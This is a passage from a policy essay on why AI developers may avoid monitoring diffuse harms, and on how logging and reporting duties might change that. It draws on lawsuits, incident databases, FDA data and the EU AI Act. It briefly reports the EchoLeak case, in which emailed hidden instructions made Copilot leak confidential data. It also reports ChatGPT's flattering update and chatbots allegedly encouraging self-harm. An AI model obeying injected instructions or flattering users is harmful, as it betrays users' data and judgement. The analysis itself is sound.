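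These cases fit the prediction, since each involves particular accounts, dates and victims. But developers have another reason to publish them. A company that exposes a hacker presents itself as having stopped the crime, and most of the blame falls on the hacker.

The law on child sexual abuse material gives a harder test. US online services must report such material to a national clearing house once they know about it, but the statute does not require them to search for it. A company could avoid the duty by not looking. OpenAI does look, and it sent about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. Part of the increase came from more people using its products and uploading images. A reporting duty that begins with knowledge does not always lead companies to avoid knowledge, at least when software can recognise the material easily and the public would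 not forgive a company for ignoring it.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies, reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 model providers for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*. The report found that providers report child sexual abuse material, but that nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are. Companies voluntarily disclose some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society. They also put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about other safety concerns. These findings are roughly what the claim predicts.

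### Reports on distress, reliance and lost skills

Two of the largest developers have nevertheless published a good deal about harms that build up over many ordinary conversations. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. In one, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million interactions and surveyed about 4,000 users. In the other, a four-week trial, researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but their heavy use might have been a cause or a result of their loneliness. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results could not show whether they would have been better off without it.

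In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI did not publish a rate for similar people who don't use ChatGPT, so the figures do not show how many of these users would have been in crisis without ChatGPT.

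Anthropic reported in June 2025 that people were seeking emotional support, advice or companionship in 2.9% of conversations with Claude. In January 2026 it analyzed about 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and published the results. It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The same month, Anthropic researchers described an experiment in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it.

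The experiment on programmers is strong evidence against a simple version of the claim. Its comparison group did not use AI, so the experiment could measure the AI's effects, and few users would notice the harm in themselves. Developers have also published more about job losses, another diffuse harm. Partnership on AI notes that several have warned about risks to entry-level workers, although they have published no research on worker abuse or on how companies source their labour.

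The expected value of monitoring may explain why developers study these harms and avoid others. A lawsuit over a weaker quiz score or a worse job market would be very unlikely to succeed, even with a perfect study as evidence, so a modest gain in knowledge or reputation can justify the cost of the research. A study of whether ChatGPT or Claude raises the suicide rate would be much riskier for its sponsor, because it could establish general causation for every plaintiff at once. None of the publications described here reports such a study.

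### Scores on post-deployment impact

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a scorecard compiled by academic researchers, measures disclosure more systematically. The researchers scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Scores ranged from 14 for Midjourney and xAI to 95 for IBM, and the average was 41. On the 36 "downstream" indicators, which cover how people use a model and how the company handles the consequences, the average was 17.8.

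Two groups of seven indicators bear most directly on monitoring:

| Group | What the indicators ask a developer to disclose |
|---|---|
| Impact | Its own products that use the model; other companies' products that use it; numbers of users; the split between consumers and businesses; the largest business customers; the largest government contracts; any assessment of benefits |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Rewards for finding flaws; a process for reporting flaws; its policy on legal action against outside researchers; major security incidents; misuse incidents; cooperation with governments; user feedback |

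Neither group includes a question about how many people the model has injured. A developer could earn all 14 points without counting injuries, so even a perfect score would show little about untraceable harms. Developers score well below 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as "systemically opaque" about how people use models and how that use affects society.

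Developers in the index are just as secretive about their training data, and the researchers suggest that copyright lawsuits give them a reason to be. This supports the broader idea that legal risk discourages disclosure. But companies clearly have some choice, since IBM earned every point for disclosures about data, computing power and other resources, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

The average score was 58 in 2024, but this does not necessarily mean that developers disclosed less in 2025, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and some of the others had become stricter. The number of companies that submitted their own reports did fall, from 14 to 7, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six companies. The index gives no credit for monitoring that a company does not disclose.

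### Whether the lawsuits came first

If developers studied diffuse harms only after people sued them, their studies would be poor evidence against the claim. The order of events is mixed:

| Date | Lawsuits and complaints | Developers' work |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | | Anthropic researchers describe sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in five AI assistants |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over her son's suicide | |
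| March 2025 | | OpenAI and MIT publish their studies of emotional reliance |
| April 2025 | Users complain that an update has made ChatGPT absurdly flattering | OpenAI withdraws the update |
| June 2025 | | Anthropic publishes figures on emotional support |
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI describes planned safeguards on the same day |
| October 2025 | | OpenAI publishes its weekly figures on users in crisis |
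| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle Garcia's case | Anthropic publishes its studies of distorted beliefs and coding skills |

The research on sycophancy came a year before Garcia's suit, so fear of such a lawsuit cannot easily explain it. OpenAI and MIT must also have started their work well before publishing it. These researchers seem to have been curious about the harms, and their employers let them publish.

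OpenAI published its figures on users in crisis two months after the Raines sued. In between, the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they monitor chatbots' effects on children, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. Any of these events could have prompted OpenAI to publish, and so could a wish to show that its latest model handled conversations with these users better.

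Commercial motives can also lead a developer to monitor, because customers leave products that work badly. This motive is weakest when users enjoy the behaviour that harms them. Before OpenAI released the flattering update in April 2025, its tests on a small share of users suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Anthropic's 2026 study similarly found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with a greater potential to distort their judgement. A developer that monitored only user satisfaction would mistake such harms for improvements.

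None of these sources isolates the causal effect of traceability on how much developers spend on monitoring. To measure it, researchers would need spending figures for each type of harm and an event that made one harm easier to trace without changing anything else. A court ruling that forced only some developers to keep their logs might be such an event. Without this evidence, the published record can show that developers' behaviour is consistent with the claim, but not that the incentive caused it.

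### Chat logs in the suicide suits

About 49,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year, nearly always for several reasons, so statistics alone are unlikely to show that a chatbot caused a particular death. After Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, his parents found months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone, so they could point to what the model had told him.

Adam's family sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint argued that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. The complaint also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If that is right, OpenAI's monitoring produced some of the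 most damaging evidence against the company, because the systems detected the danger and nobody intervened.

OpenAI relies on the same logs. In its answer to the complaint, it maintained that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that the full history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. Adam had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The logs therefore allowed both sides to argue about causation but did not settle it. An innocent developer has some reason to keep such logs, because it could use them to persuade a court that its chatbot was not responsible.

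The number of suits has grown quickly:

- In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, so that they could share evidence and settle common legal questions, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026).
- By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, as Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported. Swift added that the litigation could last for years.
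- In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the team of lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).
- In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several of the families, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

*Raine* is still at an early stage. Garcia's case against Character.AI ended in a settlement on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused her son's death. But a developer can lose a lot of money and goodwill long before a court decides that question, which gives it a reason to monitor even where causation is hard to prove.

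These suits also depend on somebody finding the conversations. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT. He had posted some of them online, and his mother's estate alleges that OpenAI refused to hand over the rest. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a separate federal suit on behalf of Soelberg's own estate is going ahead alongside the state cases. A family that doesn't have the password, or whose relative deleted his chats, might never learn that it had a case.

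Logs also matter in other kinds of cases. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. People with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly without any bad advice, but a written schedule connects this death to a specific output if her parents can show that she followed it.

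OpenAI's defence in another case suggests how knowing about a user's plans can weaken a developer's legal position. A woman sued the company over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attacker. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company replied that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. It would be harder for OpenAI to claim that it could not have known if a monitoring system had flagged his conversations. Even without such a flag, a court might reject that claim on the ground that OpenAI should have been monitoring them.

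Monitoring can itself lead to lawsuits. Two ChatGPT users have proposed a class action over the review of millions of private chats by people at outside companies, and they allege that OpenAI misled users about their privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The risk of such lawsuits adds to the cost of a developer's investigations, whatever they find.

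State governments may be able to hold developers liable for harms that individual victims cannot trace. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of their allegations resemble earlier ones against Meta, which had settled with states in August. States can often seek penalties under consumer-protection law without proving which individuals a product injured. If the states win, a developer that hasn't looked for a diffuse harm can no longer count on paying nothing for it.

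For now, the lawsuits are the clearest sign that traceability changes what developers do. Once families could produce transcripts, OpenAI announced safeguards, published figures on users in crisis and added emotional reliance to the standard tests for its new models. But this is weak evidence for a general rule, because it comes from one company during intense press coverage and political pressure. The lawsuits also concern conversations that are alarming to read, so they give developers much less reason to study harm from bland ones.

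### A visible harm that the developer could not trace

Sometimes the victims are easy to identify but the developer does not know what its model did. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Palantir's targeting system Maven, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

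This harm can be discovered without a statistical study, but the public has no record of what the model produced and how officers used it. The military and its contractor probably hold any such record. Amodei's answer is therefore not evidence that Anthropic chose not to know. Giving the developer a stronger incentive to analyse its own logs would achieve little if the customer holds the relevant ones.

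### How incidents enter the public databases

Outsiders who want to count AI harms mostly rely on public databases. Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database, usually by linking to a news story, and editors decide whether the story describes a new incident or one already listed. The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near miss in which an AI system is implicated, so nobody has to prove causation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database also runs a leaderboard of submitters to encourage more reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning reputable news media.

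A case therefore reaches these databases only if someone suspects an AI system and, usually, a journalist finds the story worth telling. A teenager's death after months of alarming conversations meets both conditions, as does a self-driving car crash. The 1,000 extra cases of depression among ten million chatbot users meet neither, so the databases would show a low count for such a harm whether it was rare or common.

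Sidhu and colleagues note that developers and deployers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and conclude that detection then depends on reports from the people affected. But those people often can't detect the harm either. Even if they could, it isn't clear how a database should record it. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question how to count an incident when one model's harm is spread across many people.

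Reports from people are still valuable for harms they can see. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. A developer that relied only on automated monitors would have missed more than a third of the incidents or noticed them later.

### A public-health analysis of incident data

The number of recorded incidents is rising, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain why this does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous to each person who uses it. The count depends on three things:

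recorded incidents = harm per unit of use × amount of use × share of harms reported

If a chatbot's audience doubles and each case becomes twice as likely to make the news, the number of reported cases will quadruple even though each user's risk has not changed.

Abraham and colleagues borrowed methods that epidemiologists have long used to work with incomplete disease counts. They started with the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. Their procedure corrects incident counts for reporting delays, divides them by a measure of use, and adjusts for swings in media attention. It then uses a statistical model to find periods when the underlying rate seems to have shifted.

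They tested the procedure on self-driving cars because California provides unusually good data for checking the results. Companies that test such cars there must report every collision and the miles driven. For 2014 to early 2025, the database held 75 self-driving incidents, described in 565 media reports. On average, reports appeared 170 days after the event, and 57% of months had no incidents.

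Even with these corrections, Abraham and colleagues found their statistical models inadequate for judging risk. They recommend that experts use the data and the models to decide which of six phases a type of harm has reached. The phases range from no recorded cases, through rapid growth, to few cases because safeguards work. A panel could make this judgement about self-driving cars with some confidence.

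Their second example, fraud using deepfakes (faked images, video or voices), shows how much harder this becomes without compulsory data. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make. Abraham and colleagues estimated the number from how many programmers had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, giving old bookmarks less weight. They used Google searches to adjust for publicity. A bookmark doesn't show that anyone used the tool, let alone for fraud, so the resulting rate is only a rough guide. They still concluded that deepfake incidents had entered a new phase and showed no sign of returning to the old one.

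Abraham and colleagues also describe how readily the public accepts weak evidence. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar conclusion to a "study".

None of these adjustments can reveal an untraceable harm. Correcting for delay or publicity only reweights cases that somebody recognised, so it misses depression that nobody connects with a chatbot. California's collision reports are a good benchmark because a collision is obvious to everyone involved, but nobody would know which cases of depression to report.

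### Medical devices that use AI

Medical device manufacturers in the United States must already tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found only 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023.

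A few products account for most of the reports. A system for identifying microbes had 319 and an app for measuring blood sugar had 275, together 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, but the four largest product categories in their table account for 82%. Most AI devices had no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a similar pattern in a different sample, in which 36 devices accounted for all 489 reports and about 650 had none.

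The devices with the most reports are not necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers of those devices may be more diligent about reporting, and that nobody can calculate an incident rate without knowing how often doctors and patients use each device. A regulator that punished high counts would discourage the companies that report most carefully.

The reports mainly describe visible failures. About 91% concern malfunctions, compared with 77% of reports for devices without AI. Only two concern deaths, and both indicated that the device was not to blame. Babic and colleagues argue that the "malfunction" category suits broken machines better than the typical faults of AI, such as performing worse for one group of patients or becoming less accurate as the population changes. For example, a scanner that misses slightly more cancers in one ethnic group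 may never be reported, because it has not broken down.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 266 such reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described actual harm, 9% consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% near misses. These percentages reflect what reporters chose to send in and do not measure how often AI devices hurt patients, because the number of uses is unknown and reports rarely separate the AI from the hardware or the person operating it.

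Doctors may also fail to notice that an AI has misled them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an experiment with 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI cut their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not reliably prevent these errors. A doctor who accepts a wrong but plausible suggestion has no reason to report a fault.

Recalls provide a partial check on the reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half of these within about 15 months of authorisation. Ren and colleagues searched for earlier warnings in the FDA's database and in safety notices from 18 European countries:

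| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| FDA reports only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

A device that appeared in both sources was much more likely to be recalled, so the reports are informative. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither, so someone must have discovered their faults another way, perhaps through the manufacturer's own testing or a customer's complaint. This is mild evidence against the claim, because it suggests that some manufacturers find and correct faults before public reports force them to. The evidence is only mild because Ren and colleagues matched records by product and company name, which can miss some reports, and because recall data don't include faults that nobody found.

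Recall rates also differed by type of device, at 12.1% for products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. This gap fits the claim, since a cracked part or a dead battery is easier to notice than a slightly worse algorithm. But the gap could also arise because hardware has more ways to fail and companies can often correct software with a routine update.

Researchers can trace a model's effects more directly when one organisation holds both the model's output and the patient's records. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe such work in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers examined 1,469 patient visits and found that an AI had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 cases, the recommendation appeared in the final notes. A later trial randomised 9,691 patients in groups and found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed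 after 14 days. The investigators attributed no serious injuries to the AI. The system would have looked dangerous if researchers had counted only the bad recommendations, though it might have looked harmless from complaints alone. They could check both recommendations and outcomes because the clinics had kept a record of the AI's advice and followed up with the patients.

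## Choosing what must be logged

A logging duty is a legal duty to record and keep specified facts about a model's operation, so a developer can no longer choose to have no evidence. In the companion chatbot example, monitoring would be financially worthwhile if a compulsory log raised a non-monitoring developer's chance of being caught from 10% to above 35%.

A log has this effect only if someone outside the company can open it and would recognise the harm in it. Even then, it reveals no harm unless someone reads it. After the 2006 crash in Wisconsin, the Cobalt's event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash, showed the ignition in "accessory" instead of "run", but GM did not begin its recall until 2014.

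### Which facts to record

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator needs when an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a bank account, causes harm. They want logs from every component of the agent, because the fault may lie in a filter or in the software that passes text to the model. The table adapts their main fields and adds the deployer's identity:

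| Record | What it can show | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Which model answered; how to rerun the case | A company may record the wrong version |
| Time and session | Whether an exchange came before the injury | Gradual harm has no clear starting time |
| Deployer | Whose service the person was using | Does not reveal what the deployer did with the answer |
| Inputs and outputs, including the developer's standing instructions | What the model received and produced | Highly private |
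| Tool calls and their results | What an agent did, such as making a purchase or deleting a file | Can take up a lot of storage |
| Safety flags and responses | What the developer's systems detected and whether anyone acted | Missing if the developer runs no detector |
| A code standing for the user | Which conversations belong to one person | Someone may work out who the person is |

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows why the text of a conversation may not be enough to explain a failure. Researchers discovered that an attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public accounts do not explain why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have mistaken them for the user's, or recognised that they came from someone else and followed them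 anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and its outputs. The written reasoning is only a clue, because it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

A duty to log safety flags could discourage developers from running detectors. In *Raine*, the 377 flagged messages became evidence against OpenAI, and a developer could avoid creating such evidence by turning its detector off. The rule should therefore also require a record of which detectors were running and when the developer changed them.

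Ezell and colleagues also recommend a change log, which lists each update to the model, its training data and the surrounding software. It contains no conversations, so a developer can keep it for years with little risk to privacy. If complaints or illnesses rise after a date, the log shows what the developer changed just before. This may not establish the cause. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in 2025, the company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem.

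### Which record helps with which obstacle

**Nobody can tell which model was involved.** Logging version and deployer identifiers addresses this directly. The medical app and the outside provider that sells it answers could attach the same code to each request, so that an investigator could match their logs. Few developers discuss this kind of tracing. Sidhu and colleagues found that, of 11 developers' published safety frameworks, only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's mentioned attribution further down the supply chain.

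A model identifier in a log is reliable only if the provider records it truthfully. Sidhu and colleagues recommend logs that reveal later tampering, but these don't help if a provider runs a cheap model and records the name of an expensive one from the start. An inspector could test for this by rerunning a sample of logged prompts on the model named in the log, provided the log also includes the settings.

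**The harm has many possible causes.** A log can show who used the chatbot, how much and when, but someone still has to link that use to what happened to those people. The developer could send an independent body a coded list of consenting users with a summary of their use. A health service would send their diagnoses under the same codes, along with records for comparable non-users. The body would then join the two sets and publish only the diagnosis rates for each group.

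If 20% of the 10 million users in the earlier example agreed, the study would have 2 million participants, more than the 1.6 million it needs. If only 10% agreed, the study would be too small. Those who agree may also differ from those who refuse, and the comparison with non-users would still have the difficulties that Parikh and colleagues describe.

Sharing regional totals would be easier. Stein and colleagues note that the UK's statistics office receives aggregated data from payment companies, and suggest a similar arrangement for AI use. But totals would hide a small effect. If a tenth of a region's people use a chatbot that raises their risk of depression by 10%, the region's rate rises by only 1%.

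**Victims do not notice the harm.** Someone then has to search many records for a pattern. Suppose a hiring model shortlists 20% of applicants from one group and 18% of equally qualified applicants from another. No applicant could see this difference, but by the sample-size formula used earlier, about 6,000 records per group would usually reveal it. The log would have to contain each decision, the applicant's qualifications and some indication of the applicant's group.

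Random sampling works for harms visible in a single conversation. Anthropic found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. At that rate, a random sample of 3,900 conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one case, although estimating the rate to within 10% would take about 500,000. To detect harms that develop over several months, such as a user losing touch with reality, the developer should sample users and follow each one's conversations over time.

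### Who keeps the log, for how long, and who may open it

Each party should log the facts it can observe. The company running the model knows the model version and the output, while the deployer knows how its staff used that output. After the Minab strike, for instance, a complete log at Anthropic might have shown what Claude produced, but not how officers used it.

A company that keeps its own log could alter it. A rule could require the company to send an outside body a daily digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the log. Any later change to the log would produce a different code, so the outside body could check whether the log had been changed without holding anyone's conversations.

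Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an incident needs investigating. They would also keep logs longer in riskier settings, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases. They report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Waiting for suspicion before extending the period works poorly for untraceable harms, because suspicion may come years later or never. The study of teenage depression that Parikh and colleagues sketch would last 12 months, and many US states allow two years or more to sue over an injury.

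A rule can use different periods for different records:

- Keep versions, times, deployers, safety flags and coded summaries of each user's activity for several years.
- Keep the full text of most conversations for a few months.
- Keep the full text for a random 1% of users for several years, with stronger protection.

With 10 million users, the last group would contain 100,000 people. That is far too few to detect a 10% rise in depression, but enough to search their past conversations for a type nobody had thought to look for.

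Access to the logs matters most to the incentive, because a log that only the developer can open does little to increase the chance that the developer is caught. Users need access to their own records, and the dispute over Soelberg's conversations suggests that the rule should also say who can obtain a user's records after the user dies. Regulators and courts need enough access to investigate a case. Ezell and colleagues would put redacted extracts in incident reports and give investigators fuller logs on request. For severe incidents, they would also let investigators examine the model itself under secure conditions.

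### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and safety-related AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market its "provider", and this may be a different company from the developer of the underlying model.

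| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give an authority access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system's operation and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

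According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify risks and major modifications, and support monitoring by providers and deployers. But the article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. The provider of a hiring system must judge for itself which events are relevant.

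The six-month minimum appears in Article 19, as reproduced by activemind.legal, and in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both articles call for a period suited to the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some systems. Both also let other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different period. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* provides access only for authorities, so a victim would need another legal route to the logs.

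These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing delays in preparing standards and national authorities. For products under Annex I, they begin on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt, as are new units of the same type and model, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

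A general-purpose chatbot is not normally high-risk, so these articles would not cover the chatbot with 10 million users. The 2026 amendments partly fill this gap. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can now order the company to keep any data needed to assess whether it is complying with the Act, but it must first have a reason to issue the order. Such an order could cover a developer's own chatbot, but it cannot recover conversations already deleted.

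The amendments also let more companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data would not be enough, restrict access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The permission removes a legal obstacle to finding the unfair hiring model. But the amendments state that it does not oblige deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias.

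### What cars' event data recorders show

Event data recorders in cars offer a precedent for compulsory logs. US rules do not require carmakers to install them, but nearly all new cars have one, and the rules specify what a recorder must store. This includes speed, accelerator and brake use, whether the driver wore a seat belt, and when the airbags inflated. Recorders save data from the five seconds before a crash, and in December 2024 NHTSA decided to lengthen this to 20 seconds.

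In the United States, the data in a car's crash recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else generally needs that person's consent or a court order to access them, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations. The European Union has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024, but they may not store information that identifies the car or its owner. Authorities there may use the data only for accident research and to check that vehicle types meet the rules. The American approach is better suited to settling individual cases, while the European one is better suited to studying crashes collectively.

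Recorders can clear a manufacturer as well as incriminate it. In 2010 NHTSA examined recorders from 58 Toyotas that had crashed after allegedly accelerating on their own. Thirty-five showed no braking, which suggested that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

There is less evidence that recorders prevent crashes. Wouters and Bos (2000) estimated that recorders reduced accidents by about 20% in company fleets in the Netherlands and Belgium. Those drivers knew their employer could check the data. The result may not apply to private motorists, who often don't know their car has a recorder and whose data usually go unread unless they crash.

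A car's recorder also has a clear trigger for saving its data, because a crash produces a sudden change in speed. A chatbot that slightly raises the risk of depression gives off no such signal, so an AI log that saved conversations only after an alarm would miss most untraceable harms.

### Privacy and aggregate analysis

Chatbot conversations can reveal far more about a person than a record of their braking does. Companies can replace names with codes, but attackers can still recover sensitive information, according to research cited by Sidhu and colleagues. They recommend collecting as little personal data as possible, but concede that this can leave too little detail to trace an incident.

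Stored conversations may also serve purposes their users never expected. In May 2025 a US judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. A logging law can limit this risk by restricting who may use the logs and for what, and by requiring a record of each time someone opens them.

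Developers can also analyse conversations without employees reading them. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model writes a description of each group. The system then discards groups with too few users and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. In a test on artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

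Aggregate analysis protects privacy by discarding information that an investigator might need. Suppose the system analyses a random 1% of users and hides any group with fewer than 50 people. If a chatbot's recipe poisoned 1,000 of its 10 million users, about ten of them would be in the sample, so the system would hide the group. Summaries can also omit the detail that mattered, and grouping separate conversations does not show how one person changed over several months. The developer cannot use the results alone to identify users who should be warned or to link anyone to a hospital record. Aggregate analysis is useful for finding common patterns of conversation, but the developer still needs protected individual records to find out whether those patterns lead to harm.

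### Zero-retention contracts, cost and evidence

Some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores none of their conversations. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest offering such contracts only to carefully selected customers. A rule could instead have the customer keep the full log and the developer keep only the model version, time, customer and amount of use. This could work well for a hospital, because it already holds its patients' records.

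Text is cheap to store. If 10 million users each have ten exchanges a day at four kilobytes per exchange, a year of conversations takes up 146 terabytes. At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping it would cost about $35,000 a year, though backups, security and staff would cost extra. But if each user's agent saved 100 one-megabyte screenshots a day, storing a year's worth would cost about $88 million a year. A rule for agents could require a text record of their actions, and screenshots for only a sample of tasks.

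Developers may also object that they would be storing evidence against themselves. That is partly the purpose of the duty, and logs can also help an innocent developer, as the Toyota recorders did. But developers who must keep logs still benefit from not reading them, especially if the harm is spread across bland conversations where outsiders are unlikely to find it.

### Models with published weights

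A developer cannot log how other people use weights it has published, and a strict logging duty could give it more reason to publish them. But Stein and colleagues point out that when an application runs an open model on a cloud service, a host still receives the usage data. A rule could therefore require the host or the deployer to keep the log. The log should include a digital fingerprint of the weights, because the deployer may have modified the model without changing its name.

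The AI Act already partly follows this approach. It exempts much open-source AI, but not high-risk systems, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. A bank that built a credit-scoring system on published weights would therefore have to keep logs once the duties apply. The amended Act also requires companies that supply general-purpose models for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will provide, even if the model is open-source.

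Nobody can realistically enforce a logging duty on people who run a model on their own computers. They could volunteer their records or answer surveys, but those who do may not be typical, and someone who uses a model to commit a crime is unlikely to take part.

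## Choosing what must be reported and who must look for it

A developer can keep perfect logs and never tell anyone what they contain, so lawmakers often add a reporting duty, a legal duty to tell an authority about specified events. Most triggers, the conditions that make an event reportable, depend on what the developer already knows. A developer may therefore monitor less to avoid finding events it would have to report.

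### How a disclosure duty can discourage investigation

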